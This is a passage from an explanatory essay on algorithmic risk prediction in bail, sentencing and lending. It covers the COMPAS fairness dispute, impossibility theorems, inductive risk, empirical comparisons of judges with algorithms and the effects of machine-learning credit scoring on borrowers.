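Adding the missing goals means deciding how to combine them. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that designers can put a goal into the objective, where the system trades it off against other goals, or make it a constraint, which the system must respect regardless of the effect on other goals. This choice can change the decisions. If a county treats each month in jail as a harm to weigh against other goals, it gets a threshold like the ones above. If it instead caps the jail at 200 places and fills them with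 the highest-risk defendants, the cut-off depends on whom the police arrest. The county might jail someone with a 10 percent risk in a month with few arrests and release someone with a 50 percent risk in a month with many, although nobody's view of liberty or safety has changed.

### Equally accurate models that jail different people

Several models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Coston and colleagues treat it as a question of reliability, and ask whether two models trained separately to predict loan defaults would make similar predictions for the same applicant.

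Two equally accurate models can give different risk estimates for half the people they assess, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 400 defendants, with 100 in each combination of having a job or not and having a phone or not. Ten of those with both miss court, as do 30 of those with only a job, 30 of those with only a phone, and 50 of those with neither. A model that uses only jobs puts people with a job at 20 percent risk and people without one at 40 percent. A model that uses only phones gives the same percentages for people with and without a phone.

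Both models are calibrated and have the same Brier score. At a threshold of 0.3, each leads the court to jail 200 people and make 160 mistakes. But their results differ for half the defendants. For example, the court would release someone with a job and no phone if it used the first model, but jail them if it used the second.

More data may not settle the matter. A model that used both facts would put everyone in the two disputed groups at 30 percent, exactly on the threshold, so jailing them and releasing them would have the same expected harm. Since the two original models are also equally accurate, the court would need some other reason to choose. It might think it worse to jail people for being out of work than for having no phone, or it might prefer the model whose mistakes less often affect people who are already badly off.

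### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over who bears the errors concerns COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been labelled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

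Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica checked the scores for calibration and found that defendants with the same score had about the same risk of reoffending, whatever their race.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 of these defendants and showed that both sides were right about the numbers. The conflict involves four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders without the label, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders with it. They always satisfy this equation:

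False-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same miss rate, their false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, and both groups have a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
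|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 233 | 93 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 12% |

In both groups, three in five labels are correct. But Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more labels, and the wrong ones go to people from a smaller pool of those who would not reoffend.

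In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Some critics said ProPublica had set its cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences at the higher cut-off they preferred. The base rates count recorded reoffending, so part of the difference between them may reflect policing.

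Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that don't have a cut-off. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. The core of the conflict takes only a few lines to show:

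1. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. The group's overall average score is bx + (1 − b)y.
2. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so bx + (1 − b)y = b.
3. Rearranged, this is (1 − b)y = b(1 − x).
4. If x and y are the same for both groups but b is not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0. Every reoffender then scores 100 percent and everyone else scores zero.

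So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless one of those two situations approximately holds. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head. The conflict would remain without the algorithm, though it might be harder to see.

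People therefore have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Without calibration, a score of six can mean a higher risk in one group than in the other, which gives a judge who knows this a reason to treat defendants differently by race. Calibration removes that reason, but Black defendants who would have done no harm are then more likely to be jailed than white defendants who would have done no harm. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by using a higher threshold for Black defendants, but it would then jail some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk.

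The harm done by unequal error rates also depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova notes that some tools exist to direct help towards the people most likely to reoffend. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work, someone wrongly rated high-risk gets support that he didn't strictly need, so the same inequality in error rates does much less harm.

### Adding accuracy and fairness together

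If accuracy and several kinds of fairness all matter, someone choosing between models needs a way to combine them. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that a model's overall value should be a weighted sum. A person first decides how good each possible result on each measure is, then multiplies each value by the weight she gives that measure and adds up the products.

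Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time and has a 15-point gap between two groups' false-positive rates, while another is right 78 percent of the time and has a 5-point gap. If each point counts the same as the last, the second model is better for anyone who values closing the gap by one point more than a fifth of a point of accuracy.

Kinney's argument for a sum rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The main premise is that if two gambles over how a model will turn out look equally good on every measure taken separately, they must be equally good overall. The theorem shows that only a weighted sum satisfies this premise.

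Some philosophers reject premises of this kind because two gambles can have the same average result on every measure while only one risks a terribly unfair outcome. Kinney replies that this objection is strong when the things being added are people's welfare, but not when they are scores on a measure. The reply is only partly convincing because a false-positive rate measures how often real people are harmed, and someone could reasonably care about the worst case.

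Kinney deliberately leaves the weights to moral and political debate, but his analysis of COMPAS shows how much other choices matter, such as how to turn each measure into a value. Among people in the Broward data who did not reoffend, the average estimated risk was nearly 44 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for everyone else. Kinney first valued each measure by dividing 1 by the size of the shortfall. This gave COMPAS 6.90 for fairness and 2.18 for accuracy measured by the Brier score, so people who cared only about fairness would rate it most highly. When he took the logarithm of the fairness value instead, it fell to 1.93, and people who cared only about the Brier score would rate COMPAS most highly.

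Kinney suggests one could accept the first result and say that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. That seems too strong, because a gap between two averages and a squared error have no common unit. The method works better for comparing two models on the same measures, which is the main use Kinney has in mind.

### Can a forecaster leave the values to others?

A natural response is to divide the work, so that the forecaster reports a probability and somebody else decides what to do about it. Philosophers of science argued over a version of this idea in the 1950s.

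Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner's point is the threshold formula in words, with "accept the hypothesis" in place of "jail the defendant".

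Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. If she reports the probability instead, each can apply their own standard.

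Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 95 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 95 percent, and that a scientist has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

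Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner and adds that values can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats one of three doses or none for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. When a slide is unclear, calling it cancer risks needless regulation, and calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. A scientist who reported only the probability of cancer at each dose would already have chosen between these risks when she counted the tumours.

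Douglas considers whether scientists could attach an error estimate to each uncertain step and carry it through to the end. Sometimes they don't know enough to do so. Studies of rare cancers often rely on death certificates, and nobody knows exactly how often these are wrong. Even when scientists can estimate the error, someone has to judge whether the estimate is reliable enough, which raises the same problem again. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele extends the argument to people who advise governments. She concludes that there are practical reasons why they can't avoid value judgements; one is that they have to report their results in a particular form.

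The arguments also apply to a county agency that gives judges a percentage for each defendant and recommends nothing. Jeffrey is right that this keeps out the most important value judgement. The agency doesn't have to decide how bad a month in jail is, and two judges with different thresholds can use the same number. That is a large practical advantage over a label such as "high risk", which has a threshold built into it.

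But the percentage depends on choices the agency has already made. It must define a missed hearing, including whether to count someone who arrives two hours late. It must also choose which facts to use. In the earlier example, a defendant in the top group has a 60 percent risk under the fine model and a 42 percent risk under the coarse one. Both models are calibrated, yet a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would jail him under the first and release him under the second. The agency may also round the result, as the PSA does when it converts points into a score from one to six, and a judge can't apply a threshold that falls inside one of the six bands.

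Rudner's objection also applies to predictions made by a computer. The computer doesn't accept hypotheses, but a person has to decide that the model is good enough to use, and how good it needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose people given a 30 percent risk of missing court miss it 26 percent of the time. The error makes no difference to a judge who jails people only when their risk is above 80 percent, but it leads a judge with a threshold of 28 percent to jail people who should have gone home. An agency that doesn't know its judges' thresholds can't tell how much error is acceptable, so it has to ask the judges or guess.

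Rudner thought scientists could make science more objective by stating exactly which value judgements they had made. For a risk score, that would mean publishing the definition of the outcome, the facts the model uses, the error rates for each group and the alternative models that did equally well. A judge or a legislature could then dispute those choices without building another model.

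## What happened when algorithms were compared with bail judges?

Researchers have compared algorithms with working judges most closely in bail decisions, partly because the law can reduce the judge's task to a prediction. Under New York law during the period covered by the best-known study, judges were supposed to base bail only on whether the defendant would return to court, not on guilt, punishment or even the risk of a new crime.

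That study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 percent, and 15 percent of those released missed court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on some of the cases, giving it each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record but not their race, and tested it on others. They call a missed hearing a "crime" for convenience, so their main result, that an algorithm could reduce crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, is about missed hearings.

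The judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and 56 percent of those released did. Either the judges failed to see the risk, or they saw it and thought jail was worse.

### Working around the missing outcomes

The researchers couldn't just let the model choose whom to jail and count the results, because the records show how defendants behaved on release only if judges had released them. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose young men with gang tattoos are higher risk and judges jail all of them, but the records don't mention tattoos. The only young men in the training data would be those without tattoos, so the model would underestimate the risk of young men as a group.

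This problem affects only one kind of disagreement. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did. Only when it would release someone whom the judge jailed does anybody have to guess. The researchers used this fact, together with differences in leniency between judges:

1. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse and period, strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants.
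2. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released about 76 percent.
3. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the algorithm did and merely set a lower threshold, all their extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third did.
4. The researchers then took the people whom the lenient judges had released, all of whom had a track record, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest first.

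The stricter group of judges had 9.9 percent fewer missed hearings than the lenient group because it jailed another 6.6 of every 100 defendants. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing another 2.8 of every 100, or a 20.1 percent reduction by jailing another 6.6.

This is the study's most secure result, since it doesn't depend on guesses about how jailed people would have behaved. But it assumes that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting dangers missing from the records. The researchers tested this by training a model only on people released by lenient judges, then using it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, whereas they would have underestimated the risk if the lenient judges had been screening out hidden dangers.

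### The simulated gains

A larger simulation let the algorithm decide every case. For people whom the judges had jailed, the researchers assumed the same rate of missed hearings as among released people with similar records. Per 1,000 defendants, the results were:

| Who decides | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people as the judges | 264 | 85 |
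| Algorithm, allowing as many missed hearings as the judges | 153 | 113 |

Anyone who wants fewer people in jail and fewer missed hearings should prefer either algorithmic option to the judges' decisions, however they weigh the two goals. The choice between the options does depend on those weights, because one prevents 28 missed hearings and the other keeps 111 people out of jail. The first is better only if preventing one missed hearing is worth jailing about four more people.

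To see how far these gains depended on the guesses, the researchers tried increasingly pessimistic ones. In the worst case, they assumed that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the 2017 working-paper version reports 14 percent fewer missed hearings or 19 percent fewer people in jail, though the rates printed beside those percentages imply gains of only about 7 and 11 percent. Either way, the algorithm still does better than the judges, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

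The researchers got similar results from 151,461 felony cases in 40 large American counties, most of which ask judges to consider the risk of new crimes as well as missed hearings. The algorithm could have prevented 19 percent of these failures while releasing the same share of defendants, or jailed about a quarter fewer people with the same number of failures.

### Race and the judges' own record

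When the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, the share of Black defendants among those jailed was slightly higher than under the judges, at 59.8 percent compared with 57.3, and the share of Hispanic defendants was slightly lower. The researchers then ranked each group separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once their numbers matched the judges'. This made almost no difference to the reduction in missed hearings. Jailing every group at the same rate still prevented 23.0 percent of missed hearings, compared with 24.7 percent without a constraint. Under either constraint, a court would have to use different thresholds for different races.

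Matching the judges is also a low standard. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the same near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate how often each racial group would commit misconduct if everyone were released. This let them compare how judges treated Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to unequal treatment of these comparable defendants and the rest to differences in risk. An algorithm that reproduces the racial mix of the judges' decisions therefore reproduces much of that unequal treatment.

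### Were the judges pursuing something else?

A judge who cares mainly about violence may look like a bad forecaster of missed hearings. To test for such omitted payoffs, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* examined other outcomes and trained more models to predict them. The table shows how much each model would have reduced each outcome with the same number of people in jail.

| The model predicts | Missed hearings | New arrests | Arrests for murder, rape or robbery |
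|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearings | −24.7% | −11.1% | −13.3% |
| New arrests | −15.0% | −17.7% | −40.9% |
| Arrests for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −57.3% |

Every model did better than the judges on every outcome, so a preference for preventing violence can't explain the judges' results. But changing the predicted outcome changes who goes to jail. A county that trains its model on missed hearings gives up most of the possible reduction in the worst violence, even though the model predicts missed hearings well.

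The researchers had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they looked for indirect evidence that judges were protecting them. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak because judges may also follow guidelines to protect themselves from blame, as Albright's work in Kentucky suggests.

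Another test repeated Goldberg's experiment on judges instead of clinicians. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. If it had jailed as many people as the second most lenient group of judges, it would have reduced missed hearings by 13.4 percent, compared with the judges' 9.9 percent. The researchers conclude that the judges were reacting to noise, such as a defendant's manner in court. That is probably true of many decisions, but the model also leaves out unusual facts, such as the expulsion from school that Hercules Shepherd faced. A judge who releases someone for such a reason will look inconsistent in this test even if the reason is good.

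*Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the New York judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor. It suggests that judges give too much weight to whatever is most noticeable. But the pattern may also reflect a value, since a judge might think it disproportionate to jail someone for two months over a petty theft, however likely they are to miss court. New York law didn't make proportionality a ground for the decision, so that judge would be breaking the rules, but not necessarily misjudging the risk.

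Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Judges may set any risk threshold, including different ones for different kinds of defendant. But among people to whom a judge applies the same threshold, an accurate judge shouldn't release those who are riskier than the ones they jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan estimates at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, because a judge who passes the test may still be forecasting badly. Replacing judges with an algorithm only in the cases where they make such mistakes improved the results. When the algorithm replaced them in every case, whether the results were better depended on the goals of policy.

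### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation of this kind shows what would happen if a court always followed the algorithm. The New York researchers say they don't propose this. They expect judges to use predictions as advice and sometimes reject them, which could make the results better or worse.

The simulation also reduces the judges' options to jail or release. Judges could release defendants outright, detain them or set bail, in which case going to jail depended on whether the defendant could pay. The study finds that judges also released very risky people without requiring any money, so not all their errors depended on who could pay. But it doesn't consider supervision, drug treatment or a reminder before the hearing, any of which might prevent a missed hearing at less cost than jail.

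### Judges who see the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges already saw risk scores with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation. Some may have wanted to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This meant that a judge would do worse than the algorithm for misreading defendants, but not for being more lenient.

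Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for serious violence.

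This partly answers the question that Grove and Meehl left open about broken legs. Most judges can't tell when they have a good reason to depart from the formula, but a few apparently can. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so 10 percent is about six people. A court would need years of data to identify such judges among its own.

Albright's Kentucky study showed that judges also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The state began recommending no money bail for people with low or moderate risk scores. McKay reports that just before this change, 90 percent of cases had such scores, but judges waived money bail in only 32 percent of those. Afterwards, judges became more lenient towards people just below the high-risk cut-off of 14 points out of 24, but not towards people just above it.

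Among defendants with identical scores, the gap between Black and white defendants in lenient bail decisions grew. Albright found that this was mainly because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Giving the same recommendation to defendants with equal scores can therefore widen a racial gap when judges are free to ignore it.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in real bail hearings. From 2017 to 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit. The judge accepted a signature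 bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score and 705 of 948 with it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same data to test whether the score improved the judge's decisions. Random assignment makes this possible despite selective labels. If two equally large groups contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, and the judge gives that bond to 600 of them in one group and 590 in the other, then the judge imposed cash bail unnecessarily on ten more people in the second group. This difference can be calculated without knowing the total in either group. Comparing the groups this way, the researchers found no significant improvement. With the score, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 75 percent of cases, up from 70 percent without it, but made about as many mistakes.

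No court let the PSA decide alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. The records show how people behaved when the judge accepted a signature bond even though the PSA had recommended cash bail. But when the judge demanded cash and the PSA had recommended a signature bond, nobody knows how the person would have behaved on the signature bond. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the uncertainty comes from those cases. They made up 9 percent of cases in one group and 7 percent in the other, so the range of possible results is fairly narrow even under the best and worst assumptions about them.

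Across that range, the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing (a threshold of 62 percent or more), or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime (26 percent or more). At lower thresholds, the data couldn't show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

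These results don't necessarily contradict the studies in which algorithms did better than judges, because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, which removes differences in leniency. In Dane County, the PSA recommended a signature bond if both six-point scores were 4 or less and there was no warning flag for violence, and cash bail otherwise. The judge was more lenient than that. The PSA may therefore have done worse than the judge because its cut-offs were too low.

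Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and prompted it to decide each case. Its decisions, too, were harsher than the judge's. Llama 3 is far behind current models, but a better model wouldn't fix the problem with the instructions, which were to require cash bail if the risk of misconduct was "too high" and to release the person if the risk of unnecessary jail was "too high". The instructions set no threshold for either risk, which left the model to make the value judgment about how to weigh them.

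The trial's published results cover about 40 percent of its cases and a single county, so they don't settle what risk scores can do elsewhere, but they fit the wider evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found only one machine-learning system in use for criminal risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts with a risk tool use a short points list, so the kind of model that did well in the New York simulation has hardly been tried.

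### When youth raises risk and lowers blame

The law can limit bail decisions to one goal, preventing misconduct. Sentencing has several goals, which can conflict. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* mentions deterrence, retribution and remorse, and warns that it would be "foolish" to claim that an algorithm makes better sentencing decisions just because it predicts reoffending better.

Virginia has used a risk tool in sentencing since 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges regularly departed from its advice by being lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for their crimes.

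Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, and their risks of reoffending are 40 and 15 percent. A rule that imprisons the riskier person would imprison the teenager. A judge who accepts both percentages but thinks the teenager is less blameworthy may imprison the 45-year-old instead. Researchers who measure only reoffending will count that decision as an error, and Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' forecasting mistakes for this reason.

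Some of the judges' departures from the tool's advice deserve more respect than others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia judges were also more lenient than the tool towards married and employed people, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied. Leniency towards the young has a recognised moral reason behind it, while harsher treatment of Black defendants looks like bias. Both reduce accuracy in the same way, so we can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

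The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had much less freedom. The law let them consider only facts that bore on a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and it expressly forbade them to punish someone for not admitting guilt. Under such a law, a judge who releases a teenager because teenagers are less to blame is using a reason that the legislature has ruled out. Youth then counts only against the defendant, as a sign of risk. The argument from accuracy is therefore stronger in bail than in sentencing, because the legislature has the authority to choose the goals and has already done so, though the law doesn't specify how much risk justifies jail.

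### The threshold the public's answers imply

Stevenson and Mayson's survey, which asked people to weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime, offers one way to fill that gap. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length, and the median respondent considers a crime as bad as N days in jail, then jailing someone for a day is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing that crime that day is at least 1 in N.

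| Crime | Days in jail judged equally bad | Risk needed to justify each day |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 | 100% |
| Robbery | 3 | 33% |
| Aggravated assault | 30 | 3.3% |

These risks are per day, so 3.3 percent amounts to about one expected assault a month. The average stay in New York's jails was about two months. A stay that long would have to prevent two aggravated assaults to be worth its harm to the detainee.

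Even a good machine-learning model identifies hardly anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes a model trained specifically to predict violence. Of the 1 percent of released defendants it rated riskiest, 22 percent were arrested for a violent crime before their cases ended. If each of those crimes was as bad as an aggravated assault, jailing one of these defendants for two months would do about nine times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson likewise conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose risk justifies detention.

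The calculation is rough. Arrests miss unreported crimes, and some violent crimes are far worse than an aggravated assault while others are milder. The survey's medians also hide disagreement, and they leave out the fear that crime causes among people who are never victims and the harm that jail does to a detainee's children. Someone who thinks a detainee's suffering should count a tenth as much as a victim's would accept jailing a person for two months if that person had a 20 percent risk of committing an assault in that time. The model's riskiest group barely meets that threshold, so the model would be useful to someone with this view, because a cruder tool might not identify the group.

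New York's judges weren't supposed to consider violence, and the survey didn't ask about missed hearings. But if a missed hearing is as bad as a burglary, which seems to overstate the harm, then even a defendant certain to miss court should spend no more than a day in jail to prevent it. A court that accepted these weights would release almost everyone and wouldn't need an algorithm to do so.

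## What did machine-learning credit scoring change in lending?

Lending seems like the easiest place to let a machine decide, because lenders record who repays and have one main goal, profit. A lender can also put a price on both of its possible mistakes, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid, whereas a judge has to weigh a month of someone's liberty against a missed hearing.

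A loan might earn the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and lose it $4,000 if she defaults. By the threshold formula, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20 percent. A more accurate model then makes the lender more money, and nobody at the company needs to argue about how to weigh the two outcomes.

But the weights reflect the lender's own interests. The calculation leaves out how a refusal harms a family that needs a car to get to work, and how a default harms the borrower, who may lose the car and find it harder to borrow again. It also leaves out the public's interest in who gets to own a home or start a business. Those interests affect the decision mainly when a law requires lenders to consider them.

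Credit records are also incomplete, because lenders see repayment only from people they lend to. Bail data have the same selective labels problem.

### Loan officers against the algorithm

A randomised experiment in car lending avoids part of this problem. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans made 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was also larger near cut-offs where a loan officer's interests were likely to conflict with the company's.

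An earlier version of Jansen and colleagues' paper, which describes a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications, also reports that the algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates. Some of the extra profit may therefore have come from charging borrowers more. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm served the lender better, but profit per loan doesn't measure how borrowers fared.

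Human lenders may also do badly because their employer has given them the wrong goal. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British high-cost lender that judged its loan examiners on a short-run measure, although the firm cared about long-run profit. They tested for bias as follows:

1. As with New York's bail judges, cases reach strict and lenient examiners more or less at random.
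2. Applicants whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse are the marginal cases.
3. If marginal immigrant applicants earn the firm more than marginal native-born ones, the examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard.

Measured by long-run profit, the examiners were biased against immigrants and older people, but they showed no bias on the short-run results the firm used to judge them. Dobbie and colleagues explain this with a model in which the short-term target leads examiners to reject people who are short of cash, even when lending to them would eventually be profitable. In this account, the target put immigrants and older applicants at a disadvantage whether or not the examiners disliked them.

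The researchers then found that a machine-learning rule trained to predict long-run profit could raise profits and remove the bias. An algorithm trained on the examiners' short-run target would presumably have learned to refuse the same people they did, so much of the improvement came from the choice of goal. Removing bias here means only that the firm earns the same from marginal applicants in each group. A customer who keeps taking out expensive loans may be very profitable for years, whether or not the loans are good for her.

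### Who gained from better predictions

Better predictions also affect borrowers unequally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default using data on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated competitive market, the machine-learning models widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

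In a column for VoxEU, however, they report that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. An invented example shows how both can happen. An old model gives 200 applicants the same 10 percent risk of default, while a new one puts half of them at 5 percent and half at 15. If the lender accepts risks up to 20 percent, all 200 get loans under either model, but the riskier half pay more under the new one, and a group with more members in that half pays more on average. If the lender accepts only risks up to 8 percent, none of the 200 qualified under the old model, but half qualify under the new one. The groups that lenders refused most often under the old model have the most to gain.

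Fuster and colleagues tested whether the change came from the new models inferring borrowers' race from other facts. They attribute most of it instead to the models' greater flexibility in relating permitted facts, such as income and loan size, to default. A ban on using race would therefore not have prevented it.

Some applicants gain little from better models because their records contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores predict default less reliably for minority and low-income applicants. The main cause was thin credit files, which list few past loans. A scoring formula that suited these groups badly contributed only a little. People with thin files look alike on paper even when their risks differ. A borrower with a 5 percent risk of default may get the 12 percent average for everyone with a similar file,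 and a lender with a 10 percent cut-off will turn her away.

No algorithm can recover information that isn't in the file, so the remedy is more data, such as a record of rent payments. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals between disadvantaged groups and others. Refusals also help keep files thin, because someone who can't get a loan has no chance to show she would repay it.

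### When a loan harms the borrower

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that making lenders approve more members of disadvantaged groups can lower the credit scores of the people it is meant to help. In the paper's simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a default risk of r can therefore expect her score to change by 75 × (1 − r) − 150 × r, so a loan lowers her score on average if r is above one third.

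Liu and colleagues assume that the lender sets its cut-off below a one-third risk of default, because a default costs it several times what a repaid loan earns. With a cut-off of 20 percent, for example, it makes no loans that lower borrowers' scores on average, but it also refuses people with risks between 20 and 33 percent, whom a loan would probably help. A fairness rule can correct this, but it can also go too far. If the law requires equal approval rates for two groups, and one group has much higher risks, the lender may have to approve people in that group with risks above one third. Their average score then falls, and they find it harder to borrow next time. Liu and colleagues found that requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can have the same effect, depending on how risks are spread within each group.

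The assumption that the lender is cautious matters a great deal. If a lender charges enough to earn as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, it will accept customers with up to a 50 percent risk of default. It would profit on average from lending to a customer with a 40 percent risk, even though her credit score would fall by an average of 15 points. Such a lender can harm borrowers even when no fairness rule applies, and a more accurate model would help it find these customers.

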